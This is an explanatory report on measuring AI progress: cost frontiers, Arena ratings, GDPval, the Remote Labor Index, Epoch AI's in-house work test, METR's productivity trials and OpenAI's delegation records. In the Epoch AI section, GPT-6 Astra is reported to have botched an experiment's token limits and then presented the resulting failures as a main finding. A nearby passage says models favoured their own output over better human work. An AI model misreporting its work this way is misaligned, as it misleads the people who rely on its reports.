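| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28 | $0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max) | 33 | $0.60 |
| Muse Wonder (max) | 44 | $6.95 |

Claude Haiku, GLM and DeepSeek each cost more than Muse Ember and score no higher. The other three entries show the best score available at each cost, known as a Pareto frontier. A complete chart would include many more models, and some of them might displace Muse Wonder from the frontier.

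Muse Wonder scores 8 points more than Muse Ember for about 50 times the cost. Its list prices are 40 times Ember's for new input and output and 50 times for cached input (*Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed*, 2026), so the higher price per token accounts for nearly all of the difference in cost. Whether the 8 points are worth the extra money depends on the work. The two models do equally well on AutomationBench-AA, one of the tests in the index.

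The same model can appear at several points on such a chart. In September 2026, on an older version of the index, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 for $0.63 per task at one reasoning setting and 61 for $0.95 at a higher one, according to Artificial Analysis. Kaliaperumal compared 15 combinations of model and setting in the GPT-5.6 family and found that 6 were off the frontier. Those 6 included every setting of Terra, the mid-priced model, because some setting of Luna or Sol always scored at least as high for the same cost or less.

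ARC Prize has published cost per task since its first o3 results in December 2024, when it called cost "a solid starting point" for measuring efficiency. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* draws a line through each model's results at different reasoning settings, and these lines typically flatten as the model reasons for longer. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard also reports cost beside accuracy.

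Charts like these separate two kinds of progress that a list of top scores combines. Suppose a chart shows the frontiers for 2024 and 2026, with cost increasing from left to right. Where the 2026 curve reaches the same score further to the left, that result has become cheaper. Where it is higher at the same cost, the same money buys a better result. If it also reaches a higher score than any on the 2024 curve, models can do something that nobody could buy in 2024 at any price on the chart.

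Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much scores improved at a fixed cost. Among the best-value models, the odds of a correct answer on GPQA Diamond rose about 3.7-fold a year, but only about 2-fold at a constant cost of running the benchmark. Measured in log-odds, roughly half of the progress coincided with higher spending. On OTIS Mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified, most of the progress remained when cost was held fixed. The GPQA result depends on which models are included, since adjusting for cost did not change the trend among the seven models that set new records.

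### The rising cost of record scores

The price of the highest score has gone up, even as the price of any given score falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The two trends are compatible. If computation becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one.

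The first o3 results are an extreme case of spending more to get a higher score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1's hidden puzzles with a budget under $10,000, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. On the 400 public puzzles, the extra computation raised the score from 82.8% to 91.5%. If cost rose in proportion to computation, the larger run on the public puzzles cost about $1.15 million, or roughly $33,000 for each of the 35 additional puzzles solved.

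The cost of a modest score on the ARC-AGI-1 test soon fell sharply. The Decoder reported that in 2025 o4-mini reached 21% for about five cents per puzzle, while the older o1-pro cost about $11 per puzzle for a similar score.

The philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) whether the growth in METR's time horizons has a similar cost. He compared models by hourly cost, which is the cost of attempting a task at the edge of a model's ability divided by the hours a person would need for it. A person's hourly cost stays about the same as tasks get longer, so a model whose hourly cost keeps rising will become less competitive even as its time horizon grows.

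Ord took his figures from a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows as testers allow more spending per task. At first the horizon grows faster than the spending, then more slowly, until it barely grows. Ord marked the point where each model's hourly cost is lowest, and the point where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

At their cheapest points, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $0.40 an hour and o3 about $40, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Costs rose sharply near the limit of the models' ability, to $13 an hour for Grok 4 and $350 for o3. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Models also fail half of the tasks at their time horizon. If failures cost as much as successes, o3's $350 becomes $700 per hour of successful work, not including the cost of checking it.

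Across the models on the chart, longer horizons went with higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that METR's trend is partly due to rising spending, and that practical uses will lag further and further behind it. He also lists serious weaknesses in this evidence. The chart includes few models, he did not plot hourly cost against release date, and METR had estimated the prices of some OpenAI models from those of o1. He suspects that these models, which are the ones that looked as expensive as people, actually cost several times less.

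Dividing the spending limit by the time horizon also makes models look more expensive than they are. A model's 50% horizon depends partly on its successes at tasks much longer than the horizon, and the limit has to be high enough for those tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon might use the whole limit on an eight-hour task but only a small part of it on a two-hour one. Dividing the model's spending on a two-hour task by two would give a lower hourly cost and a fairer comparison with the engineer.

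The cost per task can also rise because the tasks are larger. Hiring an engineer for eight hours costs eight times as much as for one, but the engineer is no less efficient. So if a model's cost per task and its time horizon both triple, it is no less competitive than before. Larger tasks can't explain the rising cost of record scores on GPQA Diamond, because its questions haven't changed since 2023.

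Epoch AI's main objection is that Ord looked only at models that were the best available when they came out. It gives the example of a job that an AI system can at first do only for $50,000. If the cost fell 10-fold each year, the fast end of Epoch's range, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At the slow end, a 5-fold fall each year, it would cost $2,000 after two years.

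The disagreement is therefore partly about how long buyers have to wait for a new ability to become affordable. If it costs 10 times what it is worth, the wait is one year if costs fall 10-fold a year, but about two years if they fall 3-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better methods alone. Epoch AI acknowledges that the fall may slow, because very small models may never become strong general agents. It also acknowledges that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of cheap distilled models, which tend to be more brittle.

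### Margins, discounts and missing prices

The price of using a model can be well above or below the cost of the computation, and developers of closed models don't publish what each model costs to run. Gundlach and colleagues removed models listed at zero, which they took to be promotions, but a seller can also charge for a model and still lose money on it. Developers of closed models also rarely change a model's token prices after release (Gundlach and colleagues found one case), so the price of an old model can stay the same while the cost of running it falls.

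One model can have two prices. The price-comparison site ModelIndex.ai lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at $1.25 per million input tokens and a "Contributor" version at $0.10. If the two versions are otherwise the same, the model would appear 12.5 times as cost-efficient in a study that used the lower price as in one that used the higher price.

The prices of some old models rose when the cheapest hosts stopped offering them, and Gundlach and colleagues excluded those increases as irrelevant to progress. A closed model such as the original GPT-4 has no current price once its developer withdraws it. To separate better models from cheaper chips, one would need to know what the same model would cost on 2026 hardware, and its 2023 price doesn't show that.

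The version of o3 that set the ARC-AGI-1 record never had a public price, and the o3 that OpenAI later released was substantially different, according to The Decoder. Estimates of the record's cost therefore vary widely. Scaling up the cost of the smaller run gives about $2,900 per puzzle, and *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* gives roughly $4,500. Data Phoenix reported an estimate for the smaller run of about $200 per puzzle, based on the price of o1-pro, and multiplying that estimate by 172 gives $34,400. Claims about how much cheaper that score has become can differ 12-fold depending on which estimate they start from.

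A fall in price, even if measured accurately, doesn't show that models have gained a new ability, but it can increase what a fixed budget achieves. The $11 spent on one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with o1-pro would pay for about 220 attempts by o4-mini. The extra attempts help on puzzles that o4-mini sometimes solves, if the user can easily tell which attempt is right.

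## Blind votes and expert grading of real work

Software can check whether an answer to an ARC-AGI puzzle is right, but it can't reliably determine which of two business plans is better, so testers ask people to judge work of that kind. Some testers collect quick votes from the public, and others pay professionals to inspect finished work and decide whether a client or an employer would accept it.

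### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, in May 2023, two months after GPT-4 came out. A visitor types any request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking competitors from paired contests. It gives each model a rating R such that

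chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

People often call these Elo ratings, after the chess system that uses the same scale. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes, one with a 200-point lead 76%, and one with a 400-point lead 91%. Each additional 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. As on the ECI, only the differences between ratings matter.

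The formula can also compare models that voters never saw side by side. Suppose a 2024 model won 64% of its votes against GPT-4, and a 2026 model wins 64% against the 2024 one. The 2026 model is then 200 points above GPT-4 and should beat it 76% of the time. Arena keeps old votes in its data, so new models can be compared with those from 2023 even after a developer withdraws a model. Few other measures of open-ended answers go back that far.

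The chain of comparisons assumes that voters want the same things throughout. If people asked for jokes in 2023 and working programs in 2026, the earlier and later votes measure different abilities. Keeping old models available for voting would help, because voters could compare them with new models on current requests.

Arena's scale has no maximum score, but it can still saturate. Suppose that 60% of requests are so easy that both answers are fine and voters choose at random. A model that wins all the remaining votes wins only 70% overall, a lead of about 147 points. Even a much stronger model could not increase that lead on the same requests.

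### What voters reward

A voter may prefer an answer for its length or neat headings, or may miss a factual error. In 2024, Arena's founders had experts label a sample of the conversations, and the experts agreed with the public's votes in 72% to 83% of cases. That is well above chance, but a model could still win some votes because its answers are pleasant to read.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who worked on Arena, measured this effect in *Does Style Matter?* (2024). They added style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

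log-odds that A beats B = (A's strength − B's strength) + β × (difference in style).

The style term covers the length of each answer and how many headings, lists and bold phrases it contains. If voters favour long answers whichever model wrote them, β accounts for that advantage and the models' strengths exclude it. Of these features, length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Arena later made the corrected ranking its default.

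The correction for length can also penalize answers unfairly, because the formula can't distinguish padding from length that gives users more of what they needed. The most trustworthy differences between models are those that appear in both the corrected and uncorrected rankings.

### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, took second place on Arena. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when Arena added it a few days later. Arena said Meta had not interpreted its policy as Arena expected, and tightened its rules.

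Later that month, Singh and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem was much wider. They found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model on Arena and publish only the result they liked, and that Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which sells competing models, though others were at universities.

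Publishing only the best score from several versions of a model inflates the result, even if the versions are equally good. Suppose a company tests 10 equally good versions and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average, by chance. With 27 versions, the excess is about 20 points, which can easily decide which model ranks first.

Singh and colleagues also objected to unequal access to data. By their estimate, Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In an experiment, training a model on Arena data roughly doubled its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of requests taken from Arena. They also found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of 243 public models to voters without announcing it, which weakens the chain of comparisons between old and new models.

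Arena replied that any developer could test models before release, and that its ranking lists only models the public can use. Arena also keeps collecting votes after a release, and the new votes gradually remove the part of a score that was due to luck. It pointed out that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge, so a gain there might not carry over to human votes.

The reply about new votes deals convincingly with luck. But if the 27 versions really differ, the company has chosen the one that Arena's visitors like best, and more votes will only confirm that preference. That version may not be better at other things. OpenAI could not have tuned the March 2023 version of GPT-4 this way, because it predates Arena. Any gain from such tuning therefore raises only later models' scores and exaggerates progress since 2023, by an amount nobody has measured.

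Arena is even less useful for separating the current leaders. In autumn 2026, its ranking of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) placed Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but their error bars overlapped, according to Improvado's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*.

### GDPval: professionals compare finished work

Arena voters rarely have to use the answers they judge. In GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, experienced professionals judge work from their own field. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors, in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished example of each. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

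Other experts then see the model's work and the professional's without knowing which is which, and rate one as better, as good as or worse than the other, as Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes. The first results came from models released over about 15 months:

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12.4% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 34.1% |
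| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 38.8% |

TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* calls these figures win rates, but OpenAI's 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1 also includes ties. OpenAI's own models finished behind Claude Opus 4.1, so OpenAI does not seem to have designed the test to favor them. In OpenAI's later results, the best model won or tied about 74% of its comparisons.

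When ties count as wins for the model, a model that equals the professionals scores more than 50%. If a share t of comparisons are ties and each side wins half of the rest, the model scores (1 + t)/2, or 60% when 20% are ties. A model that scored 74% would merely match the professionals if almost half of the comparisons were ties, so the best models had probably passed the professionals on these tasks. A model that scores 52% may still be behind them.

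Expert grading is also less precise than an exam's answer key. OpenAI found that two experts gave the same verdict in about 71% of cases. Random disagreement pulls scores toward the middle, which makes strong and weak models look more alike than they are, so it can't easily explain the rise from 12.4% to 38.8% between two of OpenAI's models on the same tasks.

The tasks come with unusually full instructions. In one, the model draws a stage plan for a band from a request that gives the title of each of the five members, the position of the input and output tables, and the numbering of the floor speakers, which runs counterclockwise from stage right. In an ordinary job, much of the work would be finding out what the band wanted. Transformer concluded that AI could already handle discrete, well-defined projects that come with all the necessary context.

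In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object instead to choosing fields by their share of GDP. They argue that AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields and that many ordinary tasks don't justify the price of the strongest models. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. These fields are a sensible choice for finding the limits of frontier models, but GDPval's broader selection is better for measuring whether models have improved at the work most people do. GDPval also has results for older models, which GDPx, released in November 2026, does not yet have.

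Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, and scores it with Elo ratings. These ratings show which models produce better work than others, but not how often any of them would beat a professional, so they can't extend the series in the table.

### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

The Remote Labor Index, introduced in October 2025 (Mazeika et al., *Remote Labor Index*, 2025), tests AI agents on whole freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, run it. Its 240 projects come from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and game development. They represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*), or at least 25 hours each on average.

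A paid professional has already completed every project, and evaluators compare the agent's files with that work. They mark each project 1 if it fails, 2 if it meets the standard and 3 if it exceeds it. The main result, the automation rate, is the share of projects that a majority of three evaluators mark 2 or 3.

At launch, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, which is 6 projects out of 240. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the results published eight months later:

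| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in Anthropic's Claude Cowork | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

With 240 projects, the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5 runs from about 11% to 21%. Its lead over Opus 4.8 is probably real, but the order of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety describes the three newest results as coming from newer models "paired with stronger agent scaffolding", so some of the rise from 2.5% is due to the better harness. Running an older model in the new harness would show how much.

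Scale Labs, the Scale AI group that publishes the leaderboard, reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators. High agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of the projects would agree on about 95% of them. To judge the evaluators, we need to know whether they agree on the few projects that pass, and the overall percentage is weak evidence of that.

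Low pass rates also hide progress among failed attempts. An agent that used to deliver corrupted video files and now delivers a watchable but amateurish video scores zero both times. To detect such changes, evaluators compare two agents' files, judge which is closer to completion and which is better made, and convert these judgments into Elo ratings.

### Why one test gives GPT-5 39% and the other 2%

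GPT-5 matched or beat professionals in 38.8% of GDPval comparisons but completed only 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Progress between tests can't explain the gap, because both results are for the same model and came within about a month of each other.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Documents, spreadsheets, slides, plans | 3D models, animation, architecture, games, data work |
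| Average human time | About 7 hours | At least 25 hours |
| Context | Detailed request, with any files needed | Client's brief and files |
| Question for the grader | Which piece of work is better? | Would a paying client accept this? |

Differences in the kind of work probably explain much of the gap. A language model can do much of GDPval by writing text or code, but many freelance projects require specialised programs and the ability to judge whether a moving image looks right. According to Scale AI, agents' early successes were in sound effects, logos and advertisements, report writing and data retrieval. These are mostly tasks that a model can finish in a few steps or do with an image or audio generator.

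Longer projects also have more parts that can fail, and one unusable file can make the whole delivery unacceptable. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, about 46% of failures involved work below professional quality, and about 36% involved incomplete or malformed files.

The pass standards differ too. On GDPval, a model can win with mediocre work if the professional's was worse. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index judge work with a client's needs in mind and can reject it for a single serious flaw. The index also has no results for a second group of freelancers attempting the same projects. Some of them would surely fail, so the human pass rate is below 100%, but how far below is unknown.

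Both tests supply a complete brief, and Brand and Burnham (2026) criticise them for this in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on the tests to go along with real usefulness, but argue that even high scores would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained.

Nobody has separated these causes by experiment. An experiment could have GDPval's experts mark each piece of work, on its own, as acceptable or not. If GPT-5's score fell from 38.8% to 10%, the pass standard would explain much of the gap. If the score barely moved, the choice of tasks would explain much of it.

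### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI came closer to the conditions of a real job by testing models on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Epoch AI says each model got roughly the context a new employee would get, with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

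Staff graded the results against a list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65%.

A score of 65% does not mean that a model did 65% of the job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns that models may be earning points on the easier items on the list, and gives examples of how one bad decision can spoil much of the rest. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a main finding about the models' abilities, which would have misled anyone who trusted the report, even if the code and charts were faultless.

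In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported a second round in November. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on the ECI. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better human work, a bias that would make them poor substitutes for the human graders.

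No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch AI maintains the test. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If testers drop tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always look too hard for models. The average score and the list of removed tasks are therefore better signs of progress than the number of passes.

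The models also worked under harsher conditions than an employee, who can ask questions and revise a rejected draft. Epoch AI's standard is appropriate for testing whether a model can work alone. A model that completes 82% of a task and then needs ten minutes of corrections might still save its user a day, or it might take more time than it saves if the mistakes are hard to find.

The October round had only 11 tasks, so small differences mean little, and Epoch AI's work is not typical of office work in general. A 17-point gap is large enough to take seriously, but it would be more convincing if other organisations found the same gap on their own tasks.

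### METR's judgement tasks

METR measures time horizons mainly with tasks that software can score. In 2026 it added tasks where the hard part is deciding what is worth doing. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that public models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, and that the models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged that the model was unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate a research project lasting several weeks.

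METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which draws on a collection of conceptual arguments that people have rated. Testers can partly measure a model's judgement by comparing its ratings with those of thoughtful people, although no program can calculate how good an argument is. Any faults in the human ratings affect the results, so a model could be marked down for being right where the raters were wrong.

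In another task, models design new evaluations and METR's staff grade the designs. Newsroom America, summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reported that the staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful. It also reported that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements seem hard to reconcile, but they can both be true if a design can clear METR's bar without being good enough to use.

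The change in grades is consistent with Kinniment and colleagues' finding of improvement, but a few broad grades are not enough to estimate a rate of progress. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Results from tasks that software can score are not a valid substitute. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1", but it limited the statement to verifiable tasks and based it mainly on a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun.

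METR depends on the companies for early access to these models. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 before METR approved the final text.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

Human reviewers and automatic tests can judge the same code very differently. A fix succeeds on SWE-bench Verified if it passes the tests, but a project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features intact.

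In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written fixes, mixed with human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's fixes, its adjusted rate is 50%.

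Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and their fixes became more acceptable over that period, though apparently more slowly than their test scores rose. METR was less sure of this difference in pace. It also noted that the models had no chance to respond to a maintainer's comments, as a human contributor would.

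Contamination may have inflated even these results. A model that memorised the original fix from its training data could reproduce code the maintainers had already accepted, which would raise its score with the human reviewers as well as on the tests.

Version 2.0 of FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, dates from October 2026 and grades a code change on whether a project's maintainer would merge it. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's own comparison. Claude Fable 5 had scored 29.3% on FrontierCode Diamond in June, before version 2.0, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). The 20-point difference may come from the model, the new version of the test or both.

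### How far back the human verdicts go

These tests measure progress best when people judge old and new models by the same standard. Only Arena's comparisons go back as far as the original GPT-4.

| Measure | Comparable results for earlier models |
|---|---|
| Arena | From 2023, though voters and their requests have changed |
| GDPval | From GPT-4o (May 2024) |
| METR's review of fixes | Models from mid-2024 to late 2025 |
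| Remote Labor Index | From October 2025, with changes of harness |
| METR's evaluation-design task | About one year, in broad grades |
| Epoch AI's work test | October and November 2026 only |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Snapshot from autumn 2026 |

GDPval gives the clearest evidence of improvement in professional work, because the same kind of expert judged GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the same tasks. Claude Fable 5's lead on the Remote Labor Index shows that improvement continued into 2026 on much harder projects. Epoch AI's results show what models in late 2026 still can't do alone, but they can't show how much worse GPT-4 would have done.

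Testers could make future comparisons easier by saving the work that models produce. Even if a developer has withdrawn a model by 2028, graders could still do a blind comparison of a report or animation it made in 2025 with newer work. Any change in the graders' standards would affect both equally.

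## Controlled trials and workplace records

Measuring how much time a model saves requires comparing people who have it with people who don't. Expert grading can't show the saving, even if graders find the model's work as good as a professional's. In a randomised controlled trial, the people who get the model, or the tasks they can use it for, are chosen at random, so the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance.

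### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers to work on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

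The programmers had to define their tasks before the coin flip because AI can inflate other measures of output. Someone with AI may write longer code that does the same thing, or split one change into three. The trial measured the effect on time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1.

AI increased the time these programmers took by an estimated 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had forecast a 24% reduction, and after the trial they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%. These errors are a good reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

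The programmers could ignore AI on any task, so access to it should not have slowed them much if they had known when it would help. Only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five and against six.

The slowdown is little evidence of how Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares with older models. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes a trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that then ran on Codex, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4. The participants had to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, and Becker and colleagues give the result as a 56% speedup. Codex was much weaker than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but a basic web server is a standard exercise that probably resembles a lot of Codex's training data. The programmers in METR's trial worked on code that they knew well and that had to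 meet strict standards.

### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results were unreliable.

| Programmers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
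| The original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of them, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new ones, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

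A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if programmers withhold the tasks it speeds up most. For example, if AI saves 5% of the time on seven tasks and 50% on three others of the same length, the average saving is 18.5%. If the programmer submits only the first seven, the trial would measure 5%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of METR's data, estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The higher figure supports METR's view that the missing tasks would have raised the estimate. The analysis can't show by how much, because the tasks with the largest expected savings may never have entered the trial.

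Other problems arose after tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Some programmers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, so they could not easily say how long each had taken.

METR (2026) concluded that AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models. This goes further than the estimates in the table, neither of which rules out zero effect.

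### Do the two trials show that models improved?

The change between the trials is clearer than either of the later results. If the intervals are 95% intervals and the trials are independent, chance alone would produce a shift as large as the one from +19% to −18% only about 2% of the time, and one as large as the shift from +19% to −4% about 3% of the time. The trials are not fully independent, since ten people took part in both, but something probably did change. The withheld tasks probably made the change look smaller than it was.

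Better models are only one possible cause. During 2025 programmers also started using agents such as Claude Code, which can work through a whole task, and they gained months of practice with AI. The trials randomized whether a programmer had AI, not whether the AI was from early or late 2025. They are therefore reasonable evidence that AI tools became more helpful to experienced programmers, but much weaker evidence that the models inside those tools improved.

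### OpenAI's records of delegated research

Workplace records avoid the problem of refusals because they cover work people are doing anyway. In November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often its coding agents finish researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the first two rows below. The last two rows come from applying METR's time-horizon formula to those percentages, using the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale.

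| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied horizons are rough estimates, especially those for 80% success, which are far shorter than the tasks in the data. By these estimates, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely grew.

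The success rates can change even if the agents don't, because researchers choose what to delegate. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the total, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% even if the agents did not improve.

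Researchers seem to have changed what they delegate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that agents' work on monitoring grew notably between January and August, which could have raised the success rate. It also reports that researchers were delegating more high-level and long tasks, which could have lowered it. OpenAI cautioned in November that its comparison does not isolate changes in capability. OpenAI could isolate them by restoring the March version of the code and giving the March tasks to the October agents.

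The scoring adds further uncertainty. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded and estimated how long a person would have taken. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention. Counting those tasks as successes would give a much higher success rate than counting only tasks completed without help.

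### Naam's comparison with METR's horizons

Naam uses records of this kind from OpenAI and Google to argue that popular forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He compares the task length at which the companies' agents succeed 80% of the time with the length predicted from the same models' ECI scores. The predicted length is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the ratios are 111 and 114.

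His largest ratios compare the companies' figures with a projection for the best models available from any company on September 1, 2026. The projection is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so OpenAI's figure must be about 12 minutes, close to the 16 minutes in the table above.

Part of this gap is between the projection and METR's tests. If success falls with task length as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would have a 50% horizon of about 107 hours. In November, METR measured that horizon at no more than 27 hours for public models, on new tasks that may be harder. So the projection could account for about a fourfold difference, separate from any effect of work inside OpenAI.

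The gap also depends on the success rate. At 50%, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours that OpenAI's October figures imply. METR counts the hours a newcomer to the project takes, and on METR's own software, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular staff. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time for a researcher who already knows the code, this difference alone could explain a 12-fold gap.

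Naam responds to three objections in an addendum, including that the ECI might not be the best basis for the comparison. This objection has some merit, because projecting from the ECI adds error that a direct measurement would avoid. But a better projection would not change how successful OpenAI's agents are at the company's work.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Claude Fable 5.2 clearly led GPT-6.2 Astra in Epoch AI's test on its own work, which gives this objection some support. Anthropic has not published comparable records, and Naam calls on it to publish them.

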